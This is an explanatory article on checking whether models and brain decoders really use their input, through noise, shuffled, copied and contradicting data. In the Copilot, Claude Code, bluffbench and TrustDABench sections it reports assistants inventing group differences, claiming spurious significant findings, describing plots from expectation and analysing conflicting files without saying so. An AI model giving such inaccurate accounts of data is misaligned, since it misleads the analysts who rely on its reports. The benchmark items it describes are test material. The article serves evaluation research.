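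Perhaps the most telling result is in the third row. Those models had never received EEG in training, so they could not have learned to decode it, yet they did about as well on EEG as the models that had trained on it. Using real EEG in both training and testing gave the best score only for T5 without teacher forcing, where it scored 1.1 points higher than using noise in both. On another mix of ZuCo recordings, that lead was 0.5 points. Jo and colleagues report a single score for each condition and no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether T5 got anything from the signal.

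A BLEU score of 14 can mean that the model has recovered nothing, because outputs like the following still earn points for common words. One reader saw the sentence "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the model trained and tested on EEG produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one", and the model trained and tested on noise produced the same words. Without teacher forcing, the EEG model's output described someone who "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", while the noise model's output described someone educated at the University of Virginia.

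### A benchmark where noise scored lower

Equal scores on EEG and noise show that these models did not use the EEG, but EEG may still contain information about language. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues argued that the ZuCo dataset was partly responsible. They compared eight models trained and tested on EEG with the same models trained and tested on noise, and the results on ZuCo were statistically indistinguishable. Their explanation is that the EEG signal for the same sentence changes from day to day, and ZuCo's readers did not repeat sentences across sessions.

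Their own benchmark, COFETT, has such repeats. Over eight days, two people read Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them, four times for some sentences and 16 for others. A model turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the sentence's meaning. The main score is the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence, so the model doesn't have to write any text. EEGPT, the best of the eight models on this measure, scored 17.13% with EEG and 6.51% with noise. On ZuCo it had scored 7.04% with EEG and 6.51% with noise. The other seven models show a similar gap on COFETT, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance on this benchmark collapses under noise.

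There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the gap almost disappears when the models have to produce text. On COFETT, EEG beat noise by only 0.08 to 0.21 BLEU-1 points, depending on the model. Second, the printed noise correlations for COFETT match those for ZuCo to two decimal places for all eight models. ZuCo's sentences are in English and COFETT's are in Chinese, so separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this match. The noise baseline may not have been rerun on COFETT.

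The repeated sentences also limit what the correlation shows. Training and test recordings came from different sessions, but the same sentences appeared in both, so a model could do well by matching a recording to a sentence from training. When the team replaced the repeats with new sentences, EEGPT's score fell to 6.96%, close to its score on noise. COFETT may well show that EEG helps a model distinguish sentences it was trained on, which is much easier than translating new ones.

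### What the noise has to match

Noise should match the real data in size, scale and variance, and it has to pass through every step that the real data does. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) gives a good example using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. A network identifies the words a person is hearing in an audiobook. A language model then chooses a likely sequence from the network's candidates and fills in words outside the network's 250-word vocabulary. The team trained the system on MEG, tested it on both MEG and noise with the same mean and standard deviation, and scored the output with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1.

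| Steps included | Noise | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Language model also chooses among candidates | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Language model also fills in missing words | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The paper's main comparison is between its best result, which scores 0.25, and words picked at random, which score 0.07. The gain is 0.18, but it falls to 0.10 when the best result is compared with noise that has passed through the same language-model steps. Much of the 0.08 difference came from the language model making the output look more like English. With another way of filling in words, noise scored 0.16.

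MEG still clearly outperforms noise at every step. But the noise appeared only at test time, so the comparison cannot show what the network had learned to use in the recordings. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, later found that the network might have learned to use something besides brain activity. They examined a widely used setup and count the 2025 work among the studies that build on it.

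In this setup, the network receives a three-second window of the recording for each word, starting when the word starts. Most words are much shorter than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap, and on average they share 90.6% of their samples. If the next word starts d samples later, then

xᵢ[n + d] = xᵢ₊₁[n]

wherever the two windows overlap. A network that sees all the windows of a sentence together can find the shift d at which they match. That gives the time between words, which is a good guide to how long the word lasted, and "the" is usually shorter than "supercalifragilistic". Jayalath and Parker Jones trained and tested the network on several kinds of input and measured its accuracy on the fifty most frequent words, where guessing would give 2%.

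| Input in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, all windows of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| One continuous synthetic signal, cut at the real word times | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each window by itself | 9.5% |
| A separate synthetic signal for each window | 5.8% |

The synthetic signals contain no brain activity, but the continuous one almost matched MEG because it preserved the overlap. Without the overlap, accuracy fell to 5.8%. This is still above 2%, possibly because the network could use each word's position in the sentence.

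The result shows why it matters whether noise is used in training or only at test time. A network trained on MEG may do badly on test-time noise because the noise has no brain activity, or because it lacks some other feature the network had learned to use, such as the overlap. Testing on noise therefore measures only whether that trained network reacts when the signal changes. Training on noise lets a network learn whatever else the input reveals, so it measures how much of the score is available without the signal.

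Someone testing a commercial assistant cannot retrain it and has to use test-time noise, so it is more important for the noise to resemble the real data closely. Matching the mean and variance is not always enough. The rentals in the bicycle table have a mean of 139 and a standard deviation of 81. Normally distributed numbers with the same mean and standard deviation would include a negative count in about 23% of six-row files, and nearly all the counts would be fractions. Drawing whole numbers between 38 and 231 is better. The tester also has to decide whether to randomise the hours and temperatures, and report that choice.

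Random tables also contain patterns by luck. If the rentals are random and all different, the two highest fall at hours 8 and 17 in one table out of 15, and a description of commuting peaks is correct for that table. Testing with several noise files is therefore better than testing with one.

### Noise that gives itself away

Doing well on real data and badly on noise is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to an EEG decoder called GLIM, and it still wrote fluent sentences from the same templates it used for real EEG. Their own system, SemKey, produced disordered fragments from noise, which they take as a sign that its sentences depend on the brain signal.

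The output does depend on the signal, but perhaps only on whether the signal looks like EEG. A program that returned gibberish when it detected noise, and otherwise returned a stock sentence about a film, would pass this test every time without decoding a word. Real decoders are not built like that, but a network trained only on EEG may break down when it receives something completely different. Elazar and colleagues raised the same problem about deleting half of an input.

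A chat assistant could pass in a similar way. Given rental counts such as −41.7 and 803.2, it might reply that the file appears to contain random or corrupted values. That is useful, but the same assistant might write about commuters whenever the numbers look reasonable. The noise test therefore gives strong evidence against a model that fails it, but only weak evidence for one that passes.

### A real recording of something else

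A harder test uses real data that belong to another item. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) shuffles the EEG recordings, assigns them at random to the test sentences, and runs them through the same decoder. It measures how close each output is in meaning to its assigned sentence and averages over several shuffles. This gives each person one average for the correct pairs and one for the shuffled pairs. The paper then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether people's correct-pair averages tend to be higher than their shuffled ones.

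A mismatched recording is still real EEG, with the usual rhythms, eye movements and electrode faults, so a model cannot reject it as odd. Shuffling keeps the same recordings and sentences but removes the link between them, so pairs of data D and answer A come from p(D) p(A) instead of p(D, A). A program that returns a stock sentence for anything resembling EEG would get the same average score on correct and shuffled pairs, so this test would catch it.

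For the bicycle file, the equivalent is to swap in another town's rentals, as described earlier. The towns have to differ in something a description would mention, such as whether the morning or evening peak is higher, so that the tester can mark the description against both. *BrainLLM* (2023), which adds brain recordings to a language model's text prompt, suggests why this is useful, because a recording from a different passage can steer the output towards that passage. A description that follows the substituted town is much better evidence of reading than a low score alone.

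A mismatched file can differ from the right one in ways unrelated to its meaning. A long sentence usually produces a long recording, and ZuCo's participants read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences in separate tasks. A decoder that recognises only the length or the reading task could therefore do better on correct pairs than on shuffled ones. Choosing a replacement recording of about the same length, from the same person and task, removes these clues. A replacement spreadsheet should have the same number of rows and cover similar dates.

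Swapping whole recordings would not have revealed the timing shortcut in MEG, either. Each recording has its own word times, so the score would fall even if the network used only those times. A tester would have to cut the wrong recording at the right sentence's word times to isolate brain activity.

### Adding noise in steps

Noise need not replace the data all at once. A tester can add a little, then more, and check whether performance declines. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, did this with GPT-5-mini in March 2026. They gave it rows from public tables, mostly with 20 solved examples, and asked it to predict a category or a number for each row. They added noise to the numeric columns, with the variance of the noise in column j set to

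ασⱼ², where α = 10^(−SNR/10)

Here σⱼ² is the column's own variance and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels the noise has 1% of the column's variance, and at 0 decibels it has as much variance as the column itself. The researchers ran each level five times and fitted a straight line

P = β₀ + β₁n + ε

where P is performance, n the severity of the noise and ε the random error. They counted a dataset as sensitive if β₁ was significantly below zero at the 5% level, using one kind of noise that was independent across columns and another that followed the columns' correlations.

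Performance declined significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tables and 5 of 21 regression tables. It did not decline significantly on one table of bicycle rentals, and on a similar table from Seoul it declined only under independent noise. By contrast, dropping words and introducing typing errors lowered performance on all four text datasets.

With two kinds of noise, chance alone could make about 13 of the 138 classification tables look sensitive, so most of the 49 declines are probably real. However, some labels don't match the printed p-values. A superconductivity table is labeled sensitive despite p-values of 0.20 for both kinds of noise, and a vertebral-column table is labeled insensitive although one of its p-values is 0.008. Correcting such cases would change the totals but leave most tables insensitive. The contrast with text is harder to interpret, because deleting words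 and adding modest errors to numbers may not remove the same amount of information.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that flat slopes may come from shortcuts or memorised associations. This would mean that the model was predicting from the column names, the dataset description or its memory. But a flat slope can have several other causes:

- The model may have had little accuracy to lose. Median accuracy on clean data was 61.8% for the insensitive tables and 69.1% for the sensitive ones, although the uncertainty on that difference includes zero.
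- One category may be so common that always choosing it scores well. In a table where few companies go bankrupt, a model that never predicts bankruptcy is usually right at every noise level.
- The noise may have missed the useful information. It left non-numeric columns alone, and the prompts showed at most ten features per row. Only one of the 17 classification tables with more than 50 features was sensitive.
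- Several columns may carry the same information, so that errors in one matter little. A model that copes with this is reading the data well.
- Performance may fall only at the highest noise level, which a straight line can miss.

When a language model's accuracy stays flat on noisy tables, a tester can help narrow down the reasons by running an ordinary statistical model on the same tables. If the statistical model's accuracy falls, the noise removed useful information and the language model probably wasn't using it. If neither model's accuracy falls, results on that table can't show whether the language model was using the data. Comparing individual predictions also helps, because a model can change many of its answers without changing how many are right.

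GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for every ten decibels of independent noise added to the iris measurements, so the model was not simply reproducing the well-known dataset from memory. But as in any test with noise, some of the decline may come from the model's reaction to impossible values, since strong noise can make a petal's width negative.

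## Does the model report differences between groups that do not differ?

Random numbers can be obviously fake, for instance when a rental count is negative. A tester can avoid this by keeping realistic values and removing only the differences between groups. The tester then asks the model how the groups differ and checks whether it still reports a difference.

### Survey responses copied under new labels

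In May 2026, the mathematician Adam Kucharski tried this with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that many companies use for quick data analysis, and described the results in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*. He labelled 2,000 simulated survey responses about emotions "UK", added a copy of the same responses labelled "US", and shuffled all 4,000 rows. When he asked how the two countries differed, Copilot reported differences mainly in "tone, intensity, and wording style".

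For a second file, he had a language model write 200 statements about career aspirations and copied them under each of five labels: US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again described national differences. When asked to dig deeper, it ran a keyword count that came out identical for every country, then offered a more detailed breakdown in which Italians were three times as likely as the British to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as business-focused as the French. Both ratios should have been exactly 1, and the breakdown contradicted the keyword count Copilot had just run.

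Copilot still reported differences when the files had no country names that could prompt stereotypes. Later that month, Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, replaced the country names in both files with neutral labels such as "Country 1" and left the responses unchanged. In the emotions file, Copilot described Country 1 as vivid and metaphorical and Country 2 as direct and absolute. In the careers file, it gave the numbered countries flags, including Canada's for Country 1 and Brazil's for Country 2.

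So Copilot invented differences even without real country names. The wording of the prompts may have been enough to cause this. Kucharski asked how the countries differed and Frailey asked Copilot to look for differences, but neither asked whether there were any.

Copilot may also have read only part of the file. The two groups match across all 4,000 rows, but the first 50 rows of a shuffled file would contain different responses for each group. Copilot could describe those rows accurately and still report a difference that doesn't exist in the full file. Frailey ran the emotions file in two Copilot modes, and both times Copilot described Country 1 as the metaphorical one. That would fit this explanation, although two runs would agree half the time by chance. Swapping the two labels throughout the file would help test the explanation. If Copilot then described Country 2 as the metaphorical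 one, it was probably describing some of the rows.

### Models that noticed the copies

Frailey gave the same files and prompts to Claude Opus 4.6, which found every time that the groups were identical and suggested the file might be a test. It wrote and ran Python scripts to count the statements. In the emotions file, for example, it found 400 distinct statements, each appearing equally often in both countries.

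The Decoder's news article *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* reports similar results for the careers file. Copilot's automatic mode and Gemini Flash 3.5 returned stereotypes, while ChatGPT Instant and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and found the copies. Copilot and Gemini also found them after the writer switched to their thinking models. But Frailey had already tried Copilot's "think deeper" setting on the emotions file, and it still invented differences. The two tests used different files and prompts, and possibly different models.

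Kucharski also used Copilot's automatic mode, which chooses a model without making clear which one answered. His result therefore applies to the default Copilot in a Microsoft 365 Business account in May 2026, and can't be attributed to a particular model.

A model that runs code can also find exact copies fairly easily, by counting distinct statements without understanding them. A model that fails this test has not read the file properly, but one that passes might still invent differences between groups of real people, who rarely use the same words.

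### Identical groups and randomly labelled groups

Frailey next had Claude write 1,000 unique responses, assigned them to five numbered countries at random, and asked for another analysis. Claude returned charts and described "real but moderate" differences in opening verbs, certainty, sentence framing and themes.

Copilot's claims about the copied responses were false because the groups were identical in the file. Randomly labelled groups come from one population but contain different data. For example, there are 20 ways to randomly label three of the six rows in the bicycle table "member" and the other three "visitor". In one of them, members have the three highest counts and average 204 rentals, compared with 75 for visitors. A model that reports those averages has read the table correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that members ride more.

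Larger groups differ less, but still by more than many people would expect. Suppose there are five random groups of 200 responses, and 20% of all responses mention a certain theme, such as helping others. The standard error of a group's percentage, which measures how far it typically strays from 20%, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. With five groups, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 2.33 standard errors, or 6.6 points. A fairly ordinary result would be 17% in one "country" and 23% in another.

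With a gap of 8 points, such as 16% against 24%, a model could write that one country mentions the theme 1.5 times as often as another. Chance produces a gap at least that large for about 27% of such themes. The gap would be significant in an ordinary two-group test of the highest country against the lowest, with a p-value of about 0.046. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) But that p-value is valid only if the two groups were not chosen because they were furthest apart.

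An analyst who searches many themes is even more likely to find a large gap. The table below assumes independent themes, each with 20% prevalence. Any one theme has only a 5% chance of showing a gap of 10.9 points or more.

| Themes searched | Chance of at least one gap of 8 points or more | Chance of at least one gap of 10.9 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% |
| 5 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
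| 20 | 99.8% | 64% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Claude was free to look for differences in verbs, certainty, framing and themes, so it was likely to find some. "Real" is a fair word for differences in the file, but a reader would take it to mean that the countries themselves differ. To check this, an analyst can shuffle the country labels a few thousand times, record the largest gap across all the themes each time, and count how often it matches or exceeds the reported one.

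### Searching noise for a finding

Kucharski saw the effect of such a search in another experiment, which he describes in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. He simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, all random noise, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for interesting patterns. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019.

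He then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons it had made. Claude counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value by 25 to get 0.475, and withdrew the finding. It could evidently make the correction, but did so only when prompted. With 25 independent tests and no real differences, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower 38% of the time.

A new session with the same data produced different findings, each with an explanation of why it might matter. The strongest was that women had 12.4 leisure activities a month and men had 5.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. This difference would still be significant after correcting for 25 tests, because 25 × 0.0001 is only 0.0025. In the first session, the model reported checking all the group comparisons, yet the lowest p-value it gave was 0.019. Either it missed a much larger difference in that session or it got the numbers wrong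 in the second, so multiple testing probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Controlled studies of data with no effect

These blog posts and the news article show that the failures happen, but they report too few runs to show how often. The number of runs matters because an AI analyst's conclusions vary a lot. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave four language models a hypothesis to test on each of three datasets and found that independent runs often reached opposite verdicts. Telling the models to be sceptical or to seek confirmation changed how often they supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points.

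In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 0, but the average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", did not lower the ratings, much as neutral country labels did not stop Copilot from reporting differences.

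The ratings are hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would count as an error here because the right answer is at one end. They also included no treatments that worked, so a model that ignored the patient data and rated every treatment 40 would look biased. All three models are also old.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did include real effects in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. They gave AI agents hypotheses to test on real datasets and on copies with randomly permuted columns. Like randomly labelling groups, permuting the columns leaves only chance patterns. The agents were supposed to confirm no more than 10% of hypotheses on the permuted data. The table shows the results for DiscoveryBench, which covers six fields, and for a set of genetics hypotheses about the immune protein interleukin-2.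 The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet except where the table lists o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Agent | DiscoveryBench, false confirmations | DiscoveryBench, real effects found | Interleukin-2, false confirmations | Interleukin-2, real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 14.5% | 37.8% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| CodeGen with o1 | 24.8% | 41.9% | 1.3% | 25.0% |
| ReAct | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
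| Self-Refine | 11.7% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Popper, the team's own system | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |

ReAct made no errors on the permuted interleukin-2 data, but this means little because it rarely confirmed anything. A test that uses copied or randomly labelled groups should also include a file with a real difference. Otherwise, a model that always answers "no difference" will pass.

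Popper deals directly with the problem of running many tests. It converts each p-value, p, into an e-value,

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

and multiplies the e-values together. If there is no effect and the p-values are valid, each e-value averages at most 1 given the earlier results, so the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. Popper confirms a hypothesis only if it does. With κ at 0.5, Claude Code's p-value of 0.019 would give an e-value of about 3.6, which falls short even before the other tests count against it. The method still relies on the agent to run valid tests and read them correctly. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of Popper's failures, at 35.9%.

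A more recent agent did fairly well on data without an effect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex yes/no questions about 11 published datasets. They ran it 100 times on each original dataset and 100 times on versions with every column shuffled, varying details such as column names and the wording of the question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong "no") to 100 (strong "yes"). Its average answers on the shuffled datasets were all on the "no" side, ranging from 7 to 32.

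When the agent was asked whether instructors' beauty affects their teaching ratings, its answers averaged 70 on the original data and 7 on the shuffled data. This is also good evidence that it was using the values, because an agent repeating a remembered finding would have given similar answers to both.

Some runs on shuffled data still produced a strong "yes". The agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Its prompt had told it to consider significance and to answer "no" when evidence was lacking, so a user who asks more casually might see more of these errors.

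To compare the answers on original and shuffled data, Rewolinski and colleagues calculated how much their distributions overlap:

OVL = ∫ min(f_original(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Each f is the estimated density of answers at score x. An overlap of 0 means complete separation, and 1 means identical distributions. The overlap was 0.28 for the question of whether smaller classes go with better school results. This was above the team's limit of 0.2, and they concluded that the agent's "yes" might not be grounded in the data. But the agent's average score was 56 on the original data and 17 on the shuffled data, so it was clearly responding to something in the data. The overlap seems to come from variation among runs on the original file, where the standard deviation was 20 points.

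Asking the agent how sure it was was not an adequate substitute for repeated runs. A second copy of the agent reviewed each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results was only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

These controlled studies all gave the model a specific question or hypothesis. Kucharski and Frailey asked open questions about differences or patterns, so the models could keep searching until they found one. The low scores on shuffled data therefore don't show how GPT-5.2-Codex would respond to an open request like Frailey's.

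An analyst can limit the search by having a model classify each response separately and then comparing the totals. If the model can't see the country label, it can't apply a stereotype to that label, although a response may still reveal where its writer lives. Kucharski warns that classifications made this way can be inconsistent, because the model never sees the dataset as a whole. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes another danger, which is that the choice of model or prompt can itself create a significant difference where none exists. An analyst can reduce that risk by fixing the categories, model and prompt before comparing the countries.

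## Does the model notice data that contradict its expectations?

A tester can also make the values contradict what the headings suggest, instead of making them random. In the bicycle table, the tester can do this by swapping the rentals at hours 6 and 8, and those at hours 17 and 22. Rentals then peak at six in the morning and ten at night, and the three coolest hours average 158 rentals, compared with 121 for the three warmest. The headings still suggest that rentals rise at commuting times and in fine weather, so a description based on the headings alone will be wrong on both points.

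The result is easier to interpret than the result of a noise test, where a model may do badly only because the input looks strange. Every count in the swapped table is ordinary, and the prior and the data each predict a particular answer. If the model names 6 and 22 as the busiest hours, it got them from the rows, whereas 8 and 17 would come from the headings and its general knowledge of cities.

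### Reversing a famous dataset

Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, describe bluffbench, a test of this kind that they built at Posit, a company that makes software for data analysis. The model writes code to plot two columns of a dataset, receives the finished plot as an image, and describes what it sees. Eleven of the datasets are famous ones that Couch and Altman secretly altered. One is mtcars, a table of 32 cars that comes with the programming language R. They replaced each car's horsepower, h, with

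h′ = max(h) − h

Subtracting each car's horsepower from 335 reverses the order of the cars but keeps the distances between them, so the correlation between horsepower and fuel economy changes from −0.78 to +0.78. The most powerful car goes from 335 horsepower to 0, and the least powerful from 52 to 283. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all received a plot that sloped upwards but reported that fuel economy fell as horsepower rose.

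The other 13 datasets are invented, with names that suggest a relationship the data don't have. In one, exam scores have almost no correlation with weekly study hours, but students who studied 20 to 25 hours scored far higher than everyone else. All three models noticed this cluster in at least some runs. Sonnet 4.5 still added that students who studied more scored slightly better on average.

Each model was tested on each dataset three times, for 33 runs on the altered datasets and 39 on the invented ones. According to a later summary by Posit (2026), the three models were right about 10% of the time on the altered datasets and 50% to 65% of the time on the invented ones. The models may also have memorized the famous datasets that were altered, so the lower scores there probably reflect memory as well as ordinary expectations about cars and diamonds.

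Random guesses about the direction of a slope would be right half the time, so a score near 10% shows that the models were following their expectations. It doesn't show why, because a model that couldn't read the plot at all would also answer according to its expectations.

### Can the models see the plots?

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) added datasets with neutral names such as "df", "x" and "y", containing simple patterns like a rising line or a curve. They also tried giving the models only the image of the plot, without having them write the code.

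| Model | Altered famous datasets | Neutral names | Neutral names, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% or less | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 100% | 97% |

(The figures for altered datasets come from Posit's list of record scores. Opus 4.5 is not on the list, so it did not beat the 12% that Sonnet 4.5 had already reached.)

These models can clearly read a simple plot like the reversed mtcars one, so difficulty reading plots can't explain the scores on the altered datasets. It may explain some of the errors on the invented datasets, because a cluster at 20 to 25 hours is harder to spot than a rising line. The three models in the original test scored only 67% to 85% with neutral names, not far above their 50% to 65% on the invented datasets.

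Zhang and Li (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by keeping the data the same and changing only the gene names. The data were files of gene activity in which they had reversed the evidence. Hiding the names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

### The correct description that a model ignored

One remedy Altman and Couch tried also shows that the model's errors did not come mainly from an inability to read plots. They gave the plot to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, and told it to ignore the axis labels. In one test, the plot showed diamond prices altered so that larger diamonds cost less. The second copy described the downward trend correctly, but the first copy, after receiving this description, still reported that larger diamonds cost more.

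The team then inserted the correct description at the start of the first copy's reply. Scores rose, but mostly because the scorer gave credit for the inserted text, which the model usually went on to contradict.

Another remedy was to have the model write a memo before answering, describing the visual elements of the plot as if it had no knowledge of the subject. This raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92%, but neither the memo nor extra thinking time helped with the altered versions of famous datasets.

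An analyst needs to know what the columns measure, so telling a model to ignore the labels is not a general solution. Testers also have to check which data the model plotted, because Gemini 3 Pro often made up a dataset and plotted that instead of the one it received. Altman and Couch therefore doubt that its scores reflect its abilities.

### Newer models

The best score on the altered datasets rose from 12% in September 2025 to 33% in December (GPT-5.2), 67% in May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 73% in June (Claude Fable 5). With 33 runs per model, the last two scores differ by only two runs, but the rise since 2025 is far too large to be luck. Fable 5's score may understate its ability, because in almost all of its failures a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

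Better models helped more than better prompts did. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) reports the same for 107 chart questions, chosen from cases that were difficult for GPT-4V.

Posit warned in June that bluffbench may be in the training data of newer models. But in July, Posit (2026) reported that current models were mostly not fooled by the same kind of contradiction in longer and more realistic conversations. The team also reversed the test by having a model transform the data, then tampering with the result so that the plot showed the original relationship. Models reliably noticed that the transformation seemed to have had no effect, and remembering bluffbench would not help much with that.

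The successor, bluffbench2, therefore uses realistic faults in the data, such as stuck sensors or swapped columns. In one example, someone has filled in one clinic's cholesterol values from a fitted line, so those points lie exactly on it. A model gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees in the plot. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash share the best score, 16%.

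This low score has a different meaning from the low scores of 2025. When Posit's team made the faults slightly more visible, models consistently mentioned them, so the team attributes most of the misses to limits in the models' visual perception. Some models also drew a fitted line on the plot without being asked, and they were then much less likely to notice the fault.

### Files that contradict themselves

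People also expect certain things of any data file, for instance that each header belongs to one column and each fact has one value. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tests what models do when a file violates these expectations. It starts with questions that have a correct answer and alters the files in 19 ways, which it calls operators.

Seven operators destroy the evidence for the answer. Five of these remove something:

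- a necessary column
- necessary values
- a whole file
- information that only a later step needs
- structure such as the sheet names that show which month each row belongs to

The remaining two create a conflict. One gives the same fact two different values, and the other gives two columns the same header. The correct response to all seven is to decline or ask for clarification.

The other twelve operators preserve the meaning, so the model should still find the same answer. They include reordering rows, converting units, splitting a table across several files and adding irrelevant columns.

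In 1,205 tests, the evidence has been destroyed. A model gets 1 point for declining to answer and giving the right reason, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 for answering as if nothing were wrong. The 1,135 tests that preserve the meaning measure how often a change makes a model fail a question it had previously answered correctly. All the models could run code.

| Model | Score when evidence is destroyed (higher is better) | Correct answers broken when meaning is preserved (lower is better) |
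|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.0% | 16.8% |

Both kinds of change are necessary, because the tests with destroyed evidence can't expose a model that declines too readily.

Models did especially badly on conflicts, averaging 0.46%, compared with 16.49% when information was missing. Sometimes they found the conflict and continued the analysis anyway. In one test, a workbook of staff evaluations had two columns headed "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the column without ".1" at the end of its name, although the software had added that suffix only because the names were the same. It reported that 58.48% of staff were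 high performers and didn't mention that the other column would have given 69.79%.

In another test, a quality ledger listed the same batch of range hoods twice, with launch quantities of 43 and 25. The correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which quantity was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both quantities and answered 1,176.

Among the changes that preserved the data's meaning, adding rows marked as totals, samples or simulations hurt performance the most. Models counted these rows as real observations. Reordering rows or columns had comparatively little effect.

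Ten experts reviewed the tests, but some of the expected refusals are still debatable. One file listed 21 suppliers but was missing the transaction amount for one. A Gemini model averaged the other 20 amounts, as many analysts would, and got no credit. It should have mentioned the missing amount, but refusing to give any average seems excessive. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how often models give worthless answers when information is missing. This objection is weaker for the ledger, where 1,176 was wrong under either reading.

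### Values in the wrong place

A file can also be damaged in a way that a careful reader can repair. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) collected 506 questions about damaged Wikipedia tables. In some tables, the values had shifted sideways under the wrong headers. In others, part of the table had shifted up or down, so the values were beside the wrong row labels. An answer was correct if it matched the undamaged table.

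The study dates from January 2026, and a revised version tests newer models. The results below are for models that received the table as text and could run code. A "warned" model also received instructions for handling such damage.

| Damage | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, warned | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values under the wrong header | 73% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Values beside the wrong row label | 36% | 36% | 52% | 57% |

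On undamaged tables, GPT-5.4 answered 84% of questions correctly and Opus 4.6 answered 88%. Each kind of shift was tested with a different set of only about 60 questions, so some of the difference between the rows may come from the questions' difficulty.

Still, a plausible reason vertical shifts are harder is that they leave the right kind of value in every column. A sideways shift often puts the wrong kind of value in a column, such as a country name among passenger counts. If the rentals in the original bicycle table slip down by one row, the busiest hour becomes 11, and the only visible signs of the shift are an empty cell at the top and a stray 47 at the bottom.

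Knowing that cities are usually busier at 8 than at 11 would help a reader repair that table. But the reader would then be trusting a prior expectation over the layout of the file, which bluffbench counts as an error.

### When trusting the prior is rational

A model that disbelieves a suspicious file may be reasoning well. If a table shows that powerful cars use less fuel, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the table. Bayes' rule expresses this as

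posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the prior odds are low enough, even fairly strong evidence should not change the conclusion.

The argument can even apply to a description of a plot. Suppose a model expects only one mtcars plot in 1,000 to slope upwards, and it reads the direction of a slope correctly 92% of the time. If it seems to see an upward slope, the odds that the plot really slopes upwards are

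(1/999) × (0.92/0.08) ≈ 0.012

or a probability of about 1%. On these numbers, the model should conclude that it misread the plot.

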